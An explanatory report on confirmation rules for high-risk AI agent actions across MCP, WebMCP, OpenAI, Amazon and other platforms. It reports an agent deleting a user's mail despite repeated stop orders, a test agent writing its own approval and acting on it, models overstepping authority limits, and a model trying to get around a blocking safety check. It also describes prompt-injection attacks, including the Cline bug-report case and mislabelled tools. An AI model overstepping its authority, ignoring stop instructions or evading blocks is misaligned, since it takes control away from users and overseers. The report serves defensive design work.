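# Mandatory user confirmation for high-risk AI agent actions, and common security baselines across platforms

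## What a confirmation rule for AI agents is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as sending email, spending money, deleting files and running code. A confirmation is a person's explicit approval of one specific action before it runs. A confirmation rule requires the software around the agent to get that approval before certain actions. Many official documents now recommend human approval of an agent's riskier actions, but there is much less agreement on whether a standard should make it compulsory for every platform, and how that requirement should be worded.

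The best-known failure in this area occurred in February 2026, after Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and is most useful with access to nearly everything on it (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting mail. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show her typing "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", while the commands kept running. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

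How much she lost is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported an entire inbox, while an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reported hundreds of emails. All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer said the incident may not have happened, partly because another user claimed that typing "stop" would have halted the agent. Her explanation is plausible, though. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that it fits within the model's limit. By her account, the summary left out her instruction.

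In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a test mailbox of 460 emails. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. The 100 sessions branch from only 20 distinct runs, so the percentage is less precise than the sample size suggests. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval-like statement and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

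Forgetting explains much of the problem but not all of it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated office and engineering tasks. When a summary omitted the limits on an agent's authority, five models took a forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs. They took none when the researchers kept the limits in view and changed nothing else. But in another part of the study, on other tasks, models that could see their limits still overstepped them in 28 of the 300 runs that offered a chance to.

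Better summaries would help. Wang and colleagues got compliance of 93 to 96% on multiple-choice tests by keeping the user's standing instructions in a separate list. That rate is fine for an instruction like "use metric units" but too low for "don't delete my mail". The term "confirmation rule" should therefore mean a software check that holds the action until the user approves it, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. An instruction in a prompt doesn't qualify, because the model usually follows it but may not.

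OpenClaw had such a check at the time. A copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) dated two days before Yue's post describes a "safety interlock" that can hold a command until the user approves it. Her posts don't show how she had configured it.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user types "delete last year's newsletters". The client application, the program that runs the agent and interacts with the user, sends that text to the model with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case the delete function and message 4417. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says "The model never runs anything on its own". The client application either performs the operation itself or passes the request to a tool server, a service that offers tools and executes the calls. The client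 then adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces the next call. This loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

A confirmation rule needs an enforcement point, a place in the software where the call stops until someone has satisfied the rule. This point has to be outside the model, because instructions to the model change what it is likely to request but can't block a call.

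The client application is the natural place to enforce confirmation, since it has the exact call before it runs and a user is usually present. The Model Context Protocol, an open protocol for connecting client applications to tool servers, makes the host application responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions.

A tool server can also refuse or pause a call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may reply that it needs more input, and the client then collects the input and sends the call again. But the server receives only what the client sends back, so a poorly designed client could send a confirmation without asking the user. The service that carries out the action, such as a bank, can avoid this weakness by contacting its customer directly, if it has its own way to reach them.

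Some tools run on the model vendor's machines. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code this way, and the client application usually receives notice of the call after it has finished. A confirmation rule that applies only to client applications would not cover these calls.

The other complication is that a tool's name may not reveal what the agent is doing with it. Yue's screenshots show that her agent deleted mail by running terminal commands. At the enforcement point, such a call looks like "run this command", and the deletion appears only in the arguments. A rule triggered by a tool named "delete email" would not have applied.

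### What makes an action high-risk

Nobody proposes asking about everything. A rule singles out high-risk actions, and five properties do most of the work in identifying them.

Reversibility is the first criterion in most schemes. The safety instructions for OpenClaw printed in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) treat deletion, financial transactions and outbound messages as high-stakes because they are irreversible. But whether an action is reversible depends on its surroundings as much as on the action itself. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file, which can be recovered from a version-controlled repository but not from storage that keeps no old versions. In the inbox case, one of the commands in the screenshots would "trash" old mail, and whether that is permanent depends on the mail service and on how soon the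 owner notices.

Effect on other people is a separate property. An agent that sends a message in the user's name, cancels a meeting or suspends an account can affect someone who never agreed to its use. Money is the easiest property to test, since a payment has an amount and a recipient. Data sensitivity covers passwords, health records and private correspondence, where reading or copying alone can do harm. Privilege means the power an action confers or uses. Granting someone an administrator role, for example, deletes nothing and spends nothing, but it makes many later actions possible.

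Ying and colleagues built test tasks that cover much of this range. The forbidden actions include placing binding purchase orders, transferring refunds, permanently deleting records and granting privileged roles. When the limits were missing, the agents placed the unapproved order in 80% of runs and granted the privileged role in 20%. These rates don't rank the actions by risk, because they depend on how each task was set up and are a poor measure of damage. Granting an administrator role could do the most damage even if agents rarely do it.

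A task's label is a poor guide to any of these properties. According to the OpenClaw instructions, a task described as "routine" or "cleanup" may still involve sensitive operations, as Yue's cleanup task did.

Agents can do harm because of prompt injection as well as through their own mistakes. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if the user had given them. A model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Krebs on Security recounts a January 2026 case involving Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers had set an agent to sort incoming bug reports automatically. An attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a software package. Combined with several other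 weaknesses, this led to a tampered release of Cline that installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. A confirmation can interrupt such an attack because approval has to come from outside the text the attacker controls.

Judging actions one at a time can also miss an injection attack. Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Krebs on Security cites, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent reads a private file and then a malicious web page, the page can cause it to leak the file by sending a message. Reading the file and sending the message each look harmless when judged separately.

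### Five questions for any rule

A confirmation rule, whether in a product or in a standard, has to settle five things:

1. Which actions trigger it?
2. Who decides that?
3. What does the person see?
4. What exactly does the yes cover?
5. What happens when nobody answers?

The later version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* is a good example because it answers all of these questions and some of the answers are optional.

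OpenClaw users can set the trigger to every command, no commands, or only commands missing from a list they have approved. Such a list is a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a class of actions. Standing rules exist because of approval fatigue, which means that people pay less attention as they answer more permission prompts (the messages that ask for confirmation), and those who see many end up approving nearly everything. A trigger that is too broad can therefore defeat the confirmation rule, as can one that is too narrow.

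Who sets the trigger matters just as much. In OpenClaw, whoever controls the machine sets it, and the stricter of two conflicting settings applies. That person can also turn the prompts off entirely with a preset called "yolo". A standard would have to decide whether to permit that, and whose description of a tool to rely on. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server can attach labels describing a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a malicious server could label its delete function harmless.

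What the person sees ought to be the call itself, with its real arguments. If the model writes a friendly summary instead, then a confused model produces a confused summary, and an injected instruction may shape the very sentence that the user approves. Raw commands have the opposite weakness: many users can't read them. (One of the commands in Yue's screenshots did carry the comment "Nuclear option". Most are less forthcoming.)

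Binding ties a confirmation to the exact action shown, so the confirmation is void if the action changes. OpenClaw stores the approved command with its arguments and working folder, and rejects the run if any of these differ later. For scripts, it also tries to tie the approval to the file, and denies the run if the file has changed since the approval. The documentation calls this check "best-effort", and a script can still load other files that nobody checked. An approval tied to an exact command can also be broad. Another comment in Yue's screenshots reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a single yes to a command like that covers every message it reaches.

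The last case is when no one answers, which may be the usual one for agents that run overnight. By default, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval if it can't reach a screen to ask on. The owner can change this so that the command runs anyway, but then the rule protects only people who are already watching. Cline's bug-sorting agent ran automatically whenever a report came in, so a rule that treated silence as consent would not have stopped any of its actions.

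### Guidance, standards, certification and law

A confirmation rule could appear in guidance, a technical standard, a certification scheme or a law. Guidance is advice from a government agency or a company, and a platform faces no direct consequence for ignoring it. A technical standard sets requirements precise enough to test whether a product meets them, but following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. In a certification scheme, an examiner checks a product against a standard and vouches for the result. A law binds everyone within its scope and imposes penalties for violations. These often work together. For example, a law may set a broad duty and leave the details to a standard.

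The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, uses a few capitalised words to show how binding each item in a standard is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. MUST means that an item is an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore an item, provided they have understood and weighed the consequences. MAY means that an item is optional. A 2017 amendment limits these meanings to the capitalised forms, so a lower-case "must" has its ordinary English sense.

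Whether a confirmation rule says MUST or SHOULD determines whether anyone can test it. If the rule is "the client MUST obtain confirmation before sending a payment", a tester can trigger a payment, leave the prompt unanswered and check whether the money moves. This is a simple conformance test, a repeatable check of whether a product meets a requirement. If the rule instead says SHOULD, the word the Model Context Protocol uses for confirmation, a product that sends the payment without waiting may still conform, because its makers might have had a good reason that the tester can't see.

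Bradner notes that the force of words like MUST depends on the standing of the document that uses them, so a MUST in a voluntary specification binds only those who choose to follow it. Bradner also wants such words kept for what interoperation requires or for behaviour that could cause harm, and warns against using them to impose a particular method. Under that advice, a specification could require an agent to get the user's approval before a payment, but not to use one company's dialog box.

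### Why a security baseline is wider

A security baseline, or floor, is a minimum set of security requirements that every product of a given type must meet. It could include user confirmation. The Model Context Protocol recommends confirmation but requires tool servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs.

Several such measures would have helped Yue without requiring her confirmation. The agent's task was to make suggestions, so read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough. A cap on deletions per minute would have given her more time to intervene, and a stop button that worked from her phone would have let her stop the agent without running to her computer.

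Confirmation also depends on the rest of the security baseline. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. A badly configured panel reveals the agent's passwords and keys to outsiders. O'Reilly says an intruder with that access can also filter or rewrite what the agent's owner sees. An owner who reads an altered message may confirm the wrong action.

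## The Model Context Protocol: confirmation recommended but not required

The Model Context Protocol is the closest thing to a common way for agents to call tools. It standardises how a client lists a server's tools, calls them and gets the results back. A tool server can connect to any client that supports the protocol, so the protocol's guidance on confirmation applies to far more products than any one company's rules.

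Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, and W3C (2025) minutes list it among the foundation's major donations. The people who run it still come largely from companies that build agents. Co-inventor David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky of Anthropic manage its releases. The Model Context Protocol blog announced in November 2026 that Luca Chang of AWS would join them.

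The main software kits for adding the Model Context Protocol to programs get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post for the protocol's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of over 400 million, a fourfold increase in the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but no other way of connecting agents to tools seems to be nearly as widely used.

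### What the text asks for

The revision of 28 July 2026 contains three recommendations about human approval, and they don't quite match. On the Model Context Protocol tools page:

- A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call.
- Applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts "for operations", with no limit on which ones.
- Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations", and SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, so that private data doesn't leak out in the arguments.

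A stop button would arguably satisfy the recommendation about denial, since the user could halt a call without ever having approved one. The recommendation about "operations" seems to cover every call, while the last recommendation covers only some. The same page leaves the form of the prompt open because "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so a client could use a dialog box, a chat message or a phone notification.

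The protocol's overview page has stricter wording, but it isn't binding. It says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where the host is the application the user runs. The page follows the convention that only capitalized keywords are binding, so this lowercase "must" doesn't require every product to confirm every tool call. The page then says that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles" and that implementors SHOULD build consent into their applications.

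Very little of this has changed since 2024. The original Model Context Protocol tools page has the same three recommendations in the same words, and the Model Context Protocol (2024) overview has the same lower-case "must" and the same concession about enforcement. The Model Context Protocol draft of the next revision keeps the wording too. The maintainers have made other rules stricter. The July release, for example, requires a client to check which login server issued an authorisation code before using the code. Unlike a confirmation, which happens on a screen, a login exchange happens in messages that software can inspect.

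### Labels that a server writes about itself

If a client is to ask only about sensitive operations, it has to know which tools perform them. Since March 2025 the protocol has let a server attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March sets out their meanings and defaults:

| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a client might do |
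|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the permission prompt |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy things, not only add them | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Treat its output as untrusted |

A client that follows the protocol's cautious defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. However, many servers ship without labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

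The protocol's developers doubted the labels from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, its other co-creator, asked during the original review how a client could use a label known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. They compromised by making every label a hint. Clients MUST treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

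Suppose a mail server labels a tool called "tidy_message" as read-only, although it permanently deletes messages. The user's client runs read-only tools without asking. When the user asks for help with old newsletters, the model requests "tidy_message" for one message. Because of the label, the client sends the call without a prompt, and the server deletes the message. All communication between client and server was valid, and the user saw nothing. A client that treated the server as untrusted would have ignored the label and used the defaults, which would have triggered a prompt. It could also have checked the tool's name and description for clues, but those came from the server too.

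The server's developer may have mislabeled the tool in this example by accident, by copying the label from another tool or by adding deletion later and forgetting to update the label. The prompt protects more against this kind of carelessness than against malice, because a malicious server that already has the mailbox password can delete the message without waiting for a call. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* accepts that a malicious local server can run any code on the user's machine as soon as the user starts it.

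A false label is more useful to an attacker who doesn't yet have the data. For example, a dictionary tool falsely labeled "read-only" might require the surrounding text as context, and a client that skips the confirmation prompt would send it a paragraph of a private contract. A user could catch this leak if the client showed the inputs before sending them.

The protocol requires clients to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server, but the maintainers report that most clients trust any server the user has installed. These clients would therefore trust the mail server's labels once the user installed it. As of March 2026, no client displayed the labels in approval prompts.

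Even an accurate label may not be enough, because it describes the tool rather than the individual call. The terminal tool that Yue's agent used to delete mail would have the same labels when it only listed files. An interest group on annotations, with members from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, is considering whether labels should be able to vary between calls.

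### When the server asks

A server can use a feature called elicitation to ask the user a question in the middle of a call, instead of relying on the client to decide when to ask. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to confirm queries that would delete data.

Under the July revision, the exchange works like this:

1. The client sends a call, such as "create project".
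2. The server does not create the project. It replies that it needs input and encloses a question about the price.
3. The client shows the question to the user.
4. The client sends the original call again with the user's answer attached.
5. The server creates the project if the answer was yes.

Earlier versions of the protocol needed a connection that stayed open while the user decided. Supabase's server doesn't keep connections open, so it hadn't offered confirmations before.

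Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) distinguishes three answers: accept, decline and cancel. Cancel covers a user closing the dialog without choosing or a browser failing to load, so a client has no reason to report a dismissed prompt as acceptance. The server must also tie each question to the identity of the client and the user. That doesn't by itself tie the answer to the price or query on the screen, but a server could store those details and compare them when the call comes back.

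The server can ask the user in two ways. In form mode, the client shows a simple form and passes on the answers, so the server has to rely on the client to ensure that a person filled it in. In URL mode, the client sends the user to an outside web page, where the user can log in and approve a payment. The client's "accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server learns the outcome from the page itself. URL mode therefore gives much better evidence of a real confirmation, but the user has to leave the client.

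Elicitation is optional for clients. The client states in each request whether it supports elicitation, and a server must not send a kind of question the client can't handle. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server can either refuse the deletion or carry it out without confirmation. A business that wants its tools to work with every client will be tempted to skip the confirmation.

### WebMCP and the web page's own dialog

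WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that brings the same idea to websites. A page can register its own functions as tools, so an agent in the browser can call "place order" instead of finding the right buttons to click. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft has editors at Microsoft and Google, but it is not a standard of W3C, the web's main standards body, or on W3C's standards track. Chrome offers the feature as a trial from version 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). In *WebMCP in 2026*, Tiwari (2026) found no mainstream agent that used such tools as of August.

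In the early 2026 draft, a page requested user confirmation by calling requestUserInteraction. Hora's *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction* gives the example of a payment. When the agent calls the page's payment tool, the page's code looks up the recipient and the account balance, then calls the function, which opens a dialog showing the recipient, the amount and the balance that would remain. The code waits for the user's response, and if the user cancels, it reports an error to the agent and does not make the payment.

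Because the website fills in the dialog from its own records, the model can't misdescribe the payment. But the user gets a dialog only if the site's developer wrote one. The tab may also be in the background when the dialog opens, so Hora suggests sending a notification. Since the dialog is part of the page, an agent that can click buttons could in principle click "Send Payment" itself. At a May meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Benjamin VanderSloot asked for a guarantee that the user would always see such a request, and worried about abusive sites overwhelming users with requests.

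The design is still changing. In June the group took up a replacement called requestUserInput, modelled on elicitation. According to W3C minutes, it agreed to specify a mode in which the page handles the interaction, and left the form and URL modes for later. Tiwari's August account of the interface includes neither function, though Chrome's guidance for developers in October still described a tool as able to request a confirmation dialog. As of August, W3C groups had not yet delivered their reviews of WebMCP's architecture, privacy and security.

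### Why the maintainers leave it to clients

The maintainers don't seem to have publicly explained why confirmation is a SHOULD. In their March post, they explained why they leave the handling of labels to clients, and those reasons partly apply to confirmation.

Whether a server's labels can be trusted depends on circumstances the protocol can't account for. A company running its own servers behind a login has good grounds to believe their labels, but someone who has installed a random server from the internet doesn't. This is a good reason for the protocol not to tell clients which labels to believe, though a weaker reason not to require a prompt when the client has no grounds for trust.

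In the post, the maintainers also distinguish hints from guarantees. If a user needs certainty that a tool can't send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach). They are right that hints can't guarantee this, because hints don't block anything. But a permission prompt does block a call if the client holds it until the user answers. A sandbox is also little help with an agent whose job is to send email or make payments, because it has to allow those actions.

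The maintainers also describe a split among the protocol's users between developers of autonomous agents, who "treat confirmations as friction" and rely on sandboxing, and large organisations, which want more labels than exist today. A universal MUST would anger those developers. Many of the companies in these discussions also build clients that a MUST would bind, so they have commercial as well as technical reasons to prefer a SHOULD.

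### If SHOULD became MUST

If the next revision changed SHOULD to MUST, clients would have to ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, but the protocol doesn't define which operations are sensitive. One client could ask about every email, another could ask only about payments over $1,000, and a third could class nothing as sensitive and never ask. All three could claim to conform.

The maintainers can define a term when a rule depends on it. For example, servers MUST NOT use form mode to ask for "sensitive information", which the elicitation page defines as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions, so a tester can check for violations such as a form that asks for a password.

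Operations are harder to define, as the WebMCP group found in May when it discussed a label for risky actions. Johann Hofmann favoured "reversible", which would distinguish drafting an email from sending it, but he wasn't sure how it would apply to a calendar invitation that goes out to other people. Victor Huang thought the invitation could be both "consequential" and "destructive", and worried that developers would apply "consequential" too loosely. Hofmann then suggested "noticeable by other people". The group agreed to collect use cases. Huang also objected to pushing sites towards confirmation dialogs at all, since a user may already have made the decision with the agent.

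A new MUST would also be hard to check from inside the protocol, because a server receives the same call whether the user read a prompt carefully or never saw one. The protocol's existing conformance tests apply to software kits, but the prompt belongs to the application that a developer builds with a kit, so someone would have to test each finished application. There are now separate specifications intended to add the enforcement that the protocol lacks. The maintainers have already written MUSTs about the user interface, even though a server can't verify that a client follows them. During elicitation, a client MUST make clear which server is asking, and before opening a link it MUST display the destination and get the user's consent.

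The more likely reason for the different treatment is that elicitation is optional. A client that supports it declares that it can put questions to a user, while tool calls also come from agents that run unattended. Under a strict MUST, an agent that pays invoices overnight would have to stop and wait for confirmation. That may be right for a large payment to a new supplier, but it would defeat the purpose of automating small, regular payments. The specification could instead count a rule the owner sets in advance as confirmation. The agent could then keep working, but unless the specification limited how broad such rules could be, an owner could approve all future actions at once and never be prompted again.

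## OpenAI's confirmations and how other platforms differ

The Model Context Protocol recommends confirmation for "sensitive operations" but lets each client decide which operations are sensitive. OpenAI has set its own rules for this several times since 2023. The first relied on labels from outside developers, and the later ones rely mostly on the model's judgement.

The labels came with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build and connect to outside services. A developer could flag each operation as consequential or not in the file describing the service. ChatGPT asked the user for confirmation before every consequential operation. For other operations, it offered an "always allow" button that let the user stop the prompts. If the developer left out the flag, ChatGPT treated a request as consequential unless it only fetched data.

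The default protected better against unwanted changes than against private data leaking through a request's arguments. The flag also had the same weakness as the protocol's labels, because the developer who wrote the operation rated its risk.

### Operator's three tiers

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Flags couldn't work there, since nobody had listed in advance what each button on each website would do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a policy that sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do, to the user or to others, and how easily someone could reverse them. It had three tiers:

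- **Confirmation.** Operator should ask before finalising an action with effects outside the conversation, such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.
- **Watch mode.** On certain sites, including email services, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refusal.** Operator should decline banking transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's launch post gave the example of deciding on a job application.

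The launch post also described a takeover mode, in which the user typed passwords and payment details and Operator took no screenshots.

To see what confirmations had to prevent, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks with no safeguards. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

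OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic, because a confirmation only helps if the user notices the error. A wrong date on a reminder, for example, is easier to miss than a wrong email address in a draft.

### How often the model asks

OpenAI measured Operator's recall, meaning how often it asked for confirmation when it needed to. Recall averaged 92% across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. In May 2025, OpenAI reran the test on a version of Operator built on its o3 model, and recall was 94% (OpenAI, 2025).

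ChatGPT agent followed two months later, adding research tools and a terminal to Operator's browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave the agent's recall as 91.0% and restated the scores of the two Operator versions as 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI warned that the test understated the true rate because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little.

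The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its July card for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of the three models in that series.

| Published | Product or model | All or general confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| May 2025 | Operator with o3 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
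| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

OpenAI gives no task count for the 2026 scores, so they may not come from the original 607 tasks. Still, the general score has barely moved in 18 months, even though the models got much better at most other tasks. If the test resembled ordinary use, an agent that took 50 actions needing confirmation would fail to ask for three or four of them. Those would probably be mostly less serious actions, since the scores for payments and important messages are close to 100%.

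Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary prompts. A model that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. Judging whether a model asks at the right times also requires knowing how often it asks when it shouldn't, which these results don't include.

For its newest flagship model, OpenAI measured what the agent did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The researchers ran each model with and without a written confirmation policy that listed when to stop and ask:

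| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a big difference to GPT-5.6 Sol but little to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful with consequential actions. Without a task count, it's hard to tell whether Astra's drop from 3.4% to 3.0% is more than noise. The tests were adversarial, so the rates are likely to be lower in normal use, but even the best model made some unauthorised payments when given the policy.

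### When the model has to apply the rule

The payments went through because the policy is an instruction to the model. Operator also relied on such instructions. Within days of its release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained its system prompt, OpenAI's standing instructions to the model. In the passage that Willison published, OpenAI instructed the model to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

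Suppose an agent like Operator has drafted an email on a webmail page and is about to click "Send". The software that passes clicks to the browser generally can't distinguish this click from earlier ones. The agent pauses for confirmation only if the model recognises the final step and writes a question to the user instead of clicking. Watch mode is more reliable in one respect, because software can check which site is open and whether the user is still there.

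The current models follow OpenAI's platform-wide policy for high-risk actions, along with any instructions that developers add. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it update the policy quickly when it finds a problem. OpenAI supplies the policy in the system message, so compaction is less likely to remove it than it was to remove Yue's instruction about her inbox. But a model can still fail to apply a rule that is in its context, as Ying and colleagues found with limits on an agent's authority.

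Long-running work makes this harder. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle recurring work across email, Slack and other services. It wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and gave the policy higher priority than it has in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks while the limits of its authority changed, often without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe.

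Prompt injection can also defeat a confirmation rule that the model applies, because an attacker may convince the model that no confirmation is needed. The models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Operator was susceptible in 23% of 31 test scenarios. OpenAI later sent dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed with harmless ones, and none succeeded. However, human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and confirmations. OpenAI changed the policy and says this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

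In a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attackers given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A software check that held every payment for user approval would still apply after a successful prompt injection, but the user might approve the attacker's payment.

In Codex, OpenAI has a second model judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it considers unsafe. This feature, called Auto-review, enforces the decision outside the agent, though a model still makes it. OpenAI tested what agents did just after Auto-review blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

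### ChatGPT's settings for connected apps

When ChatGPT uses a connected app, such as a mail service, it sends a tool call instead of clicking through a website, which gives the software something to stop. OpenAI's help page on app permissions describes three levels, and its page on connected apps adds a fourth:

- "Always ask" covers reading as well as making changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires a prompt before changes.
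- "Allow low-risk actions" approves those automatically, while riskier actions may need confirmation or fail.
- "Allow all actions" can let supported actions run with no further prompt.

The third level applies unless another setting overrides it, so by default OpenAI decides which actions are risky enough to ask about. The fourth is available only for eligible apps or accounts, and users can't select it for all their apps at once through the standard account-wide control.

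In a company workspace, administrators can choose the level for each app. Another version of OpenAI's administrator page uses different names, including "Never ask" and "Important actions", which prompts before actions that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. The newer names describe similar choices, but a company that used one set in its security policy would have to check how it matches the other.

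The settings also apply to tool servers that customers build. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, confirmation prompts depend on the app permissions and on "the action's context". Two calls to the same tool could therefore be treated differently, which the protocol's labels can't yet express. Relying on context also makes the rule harder for outsiders to test, because they would need to know which parts of the context matter.

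The same action can behave differently on two devices. *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that ChatGPT showed a confirmation dialog for a deletion on the web and on iPhones. On Android, it blocked the call without asking, and nothing reached the developer's server. The Dropbox app did show its dialog on the same Android phone. This is one developer's report, and blocking the call was the safe way to fail, but a platform could pass a conformance test on one device and fail it on another.

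### Amazon and Google

Amazon gives more of the work to the developer. Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents, has two built-in ways to involve a person, which AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets out. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

With user confirmation, the agent pauses before running a chosen function and sends the function's name and arguments to the developer's application, which asks the user to approve or reject the call. With return of control, the agent hands the whole call to the application, which can show it to the user, check it, change the arguments or reject it. A developer can turn on user confirmation for a single function, while return of control covers every action in a group.

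In both cases, the developer builds the confirmation screen and decides what happens if nobody answers. Bedrock can hold the call, but it can't detect whether anyone saw the confirmation request. A tool server that relies on a client has the same limitation.

AWS also advises developers on which actions should require approval. Reading needs none, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. AWS says ordinary code should make the final classification, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled by the same injected text and rate a dangerous action as harmless. It would accept a model's rating as one input if fixed rules check it.

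Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025, updated September 2026) is Amazon's guide to designing confirmation prompts. A routine tool call gets a dialog with the tool's name, a short explanation and a choice between "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". A single consequential action gets a choice to approve or reject. Before an irreversible action on a single resource, the user has to type a confirmation phrase. The guide tells designers to cancel the action if the user doesn't respond, and never to preselect the approve button for risky operations.

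These are good defaults, but the design has two problems. It puts a tool's arguments in an expandable section, which keeps the dialog compact but can hide important details. Its "Always allow" option also covers all future calls to the same tool in every conversation. Under AWS's security guidance, developers shouldn't issue such unlimited grants and should tie each one to a specific command, resource or form of argument. Cloudscape reserves the option for routine tools, so the conflict is partly about what counts as routine.

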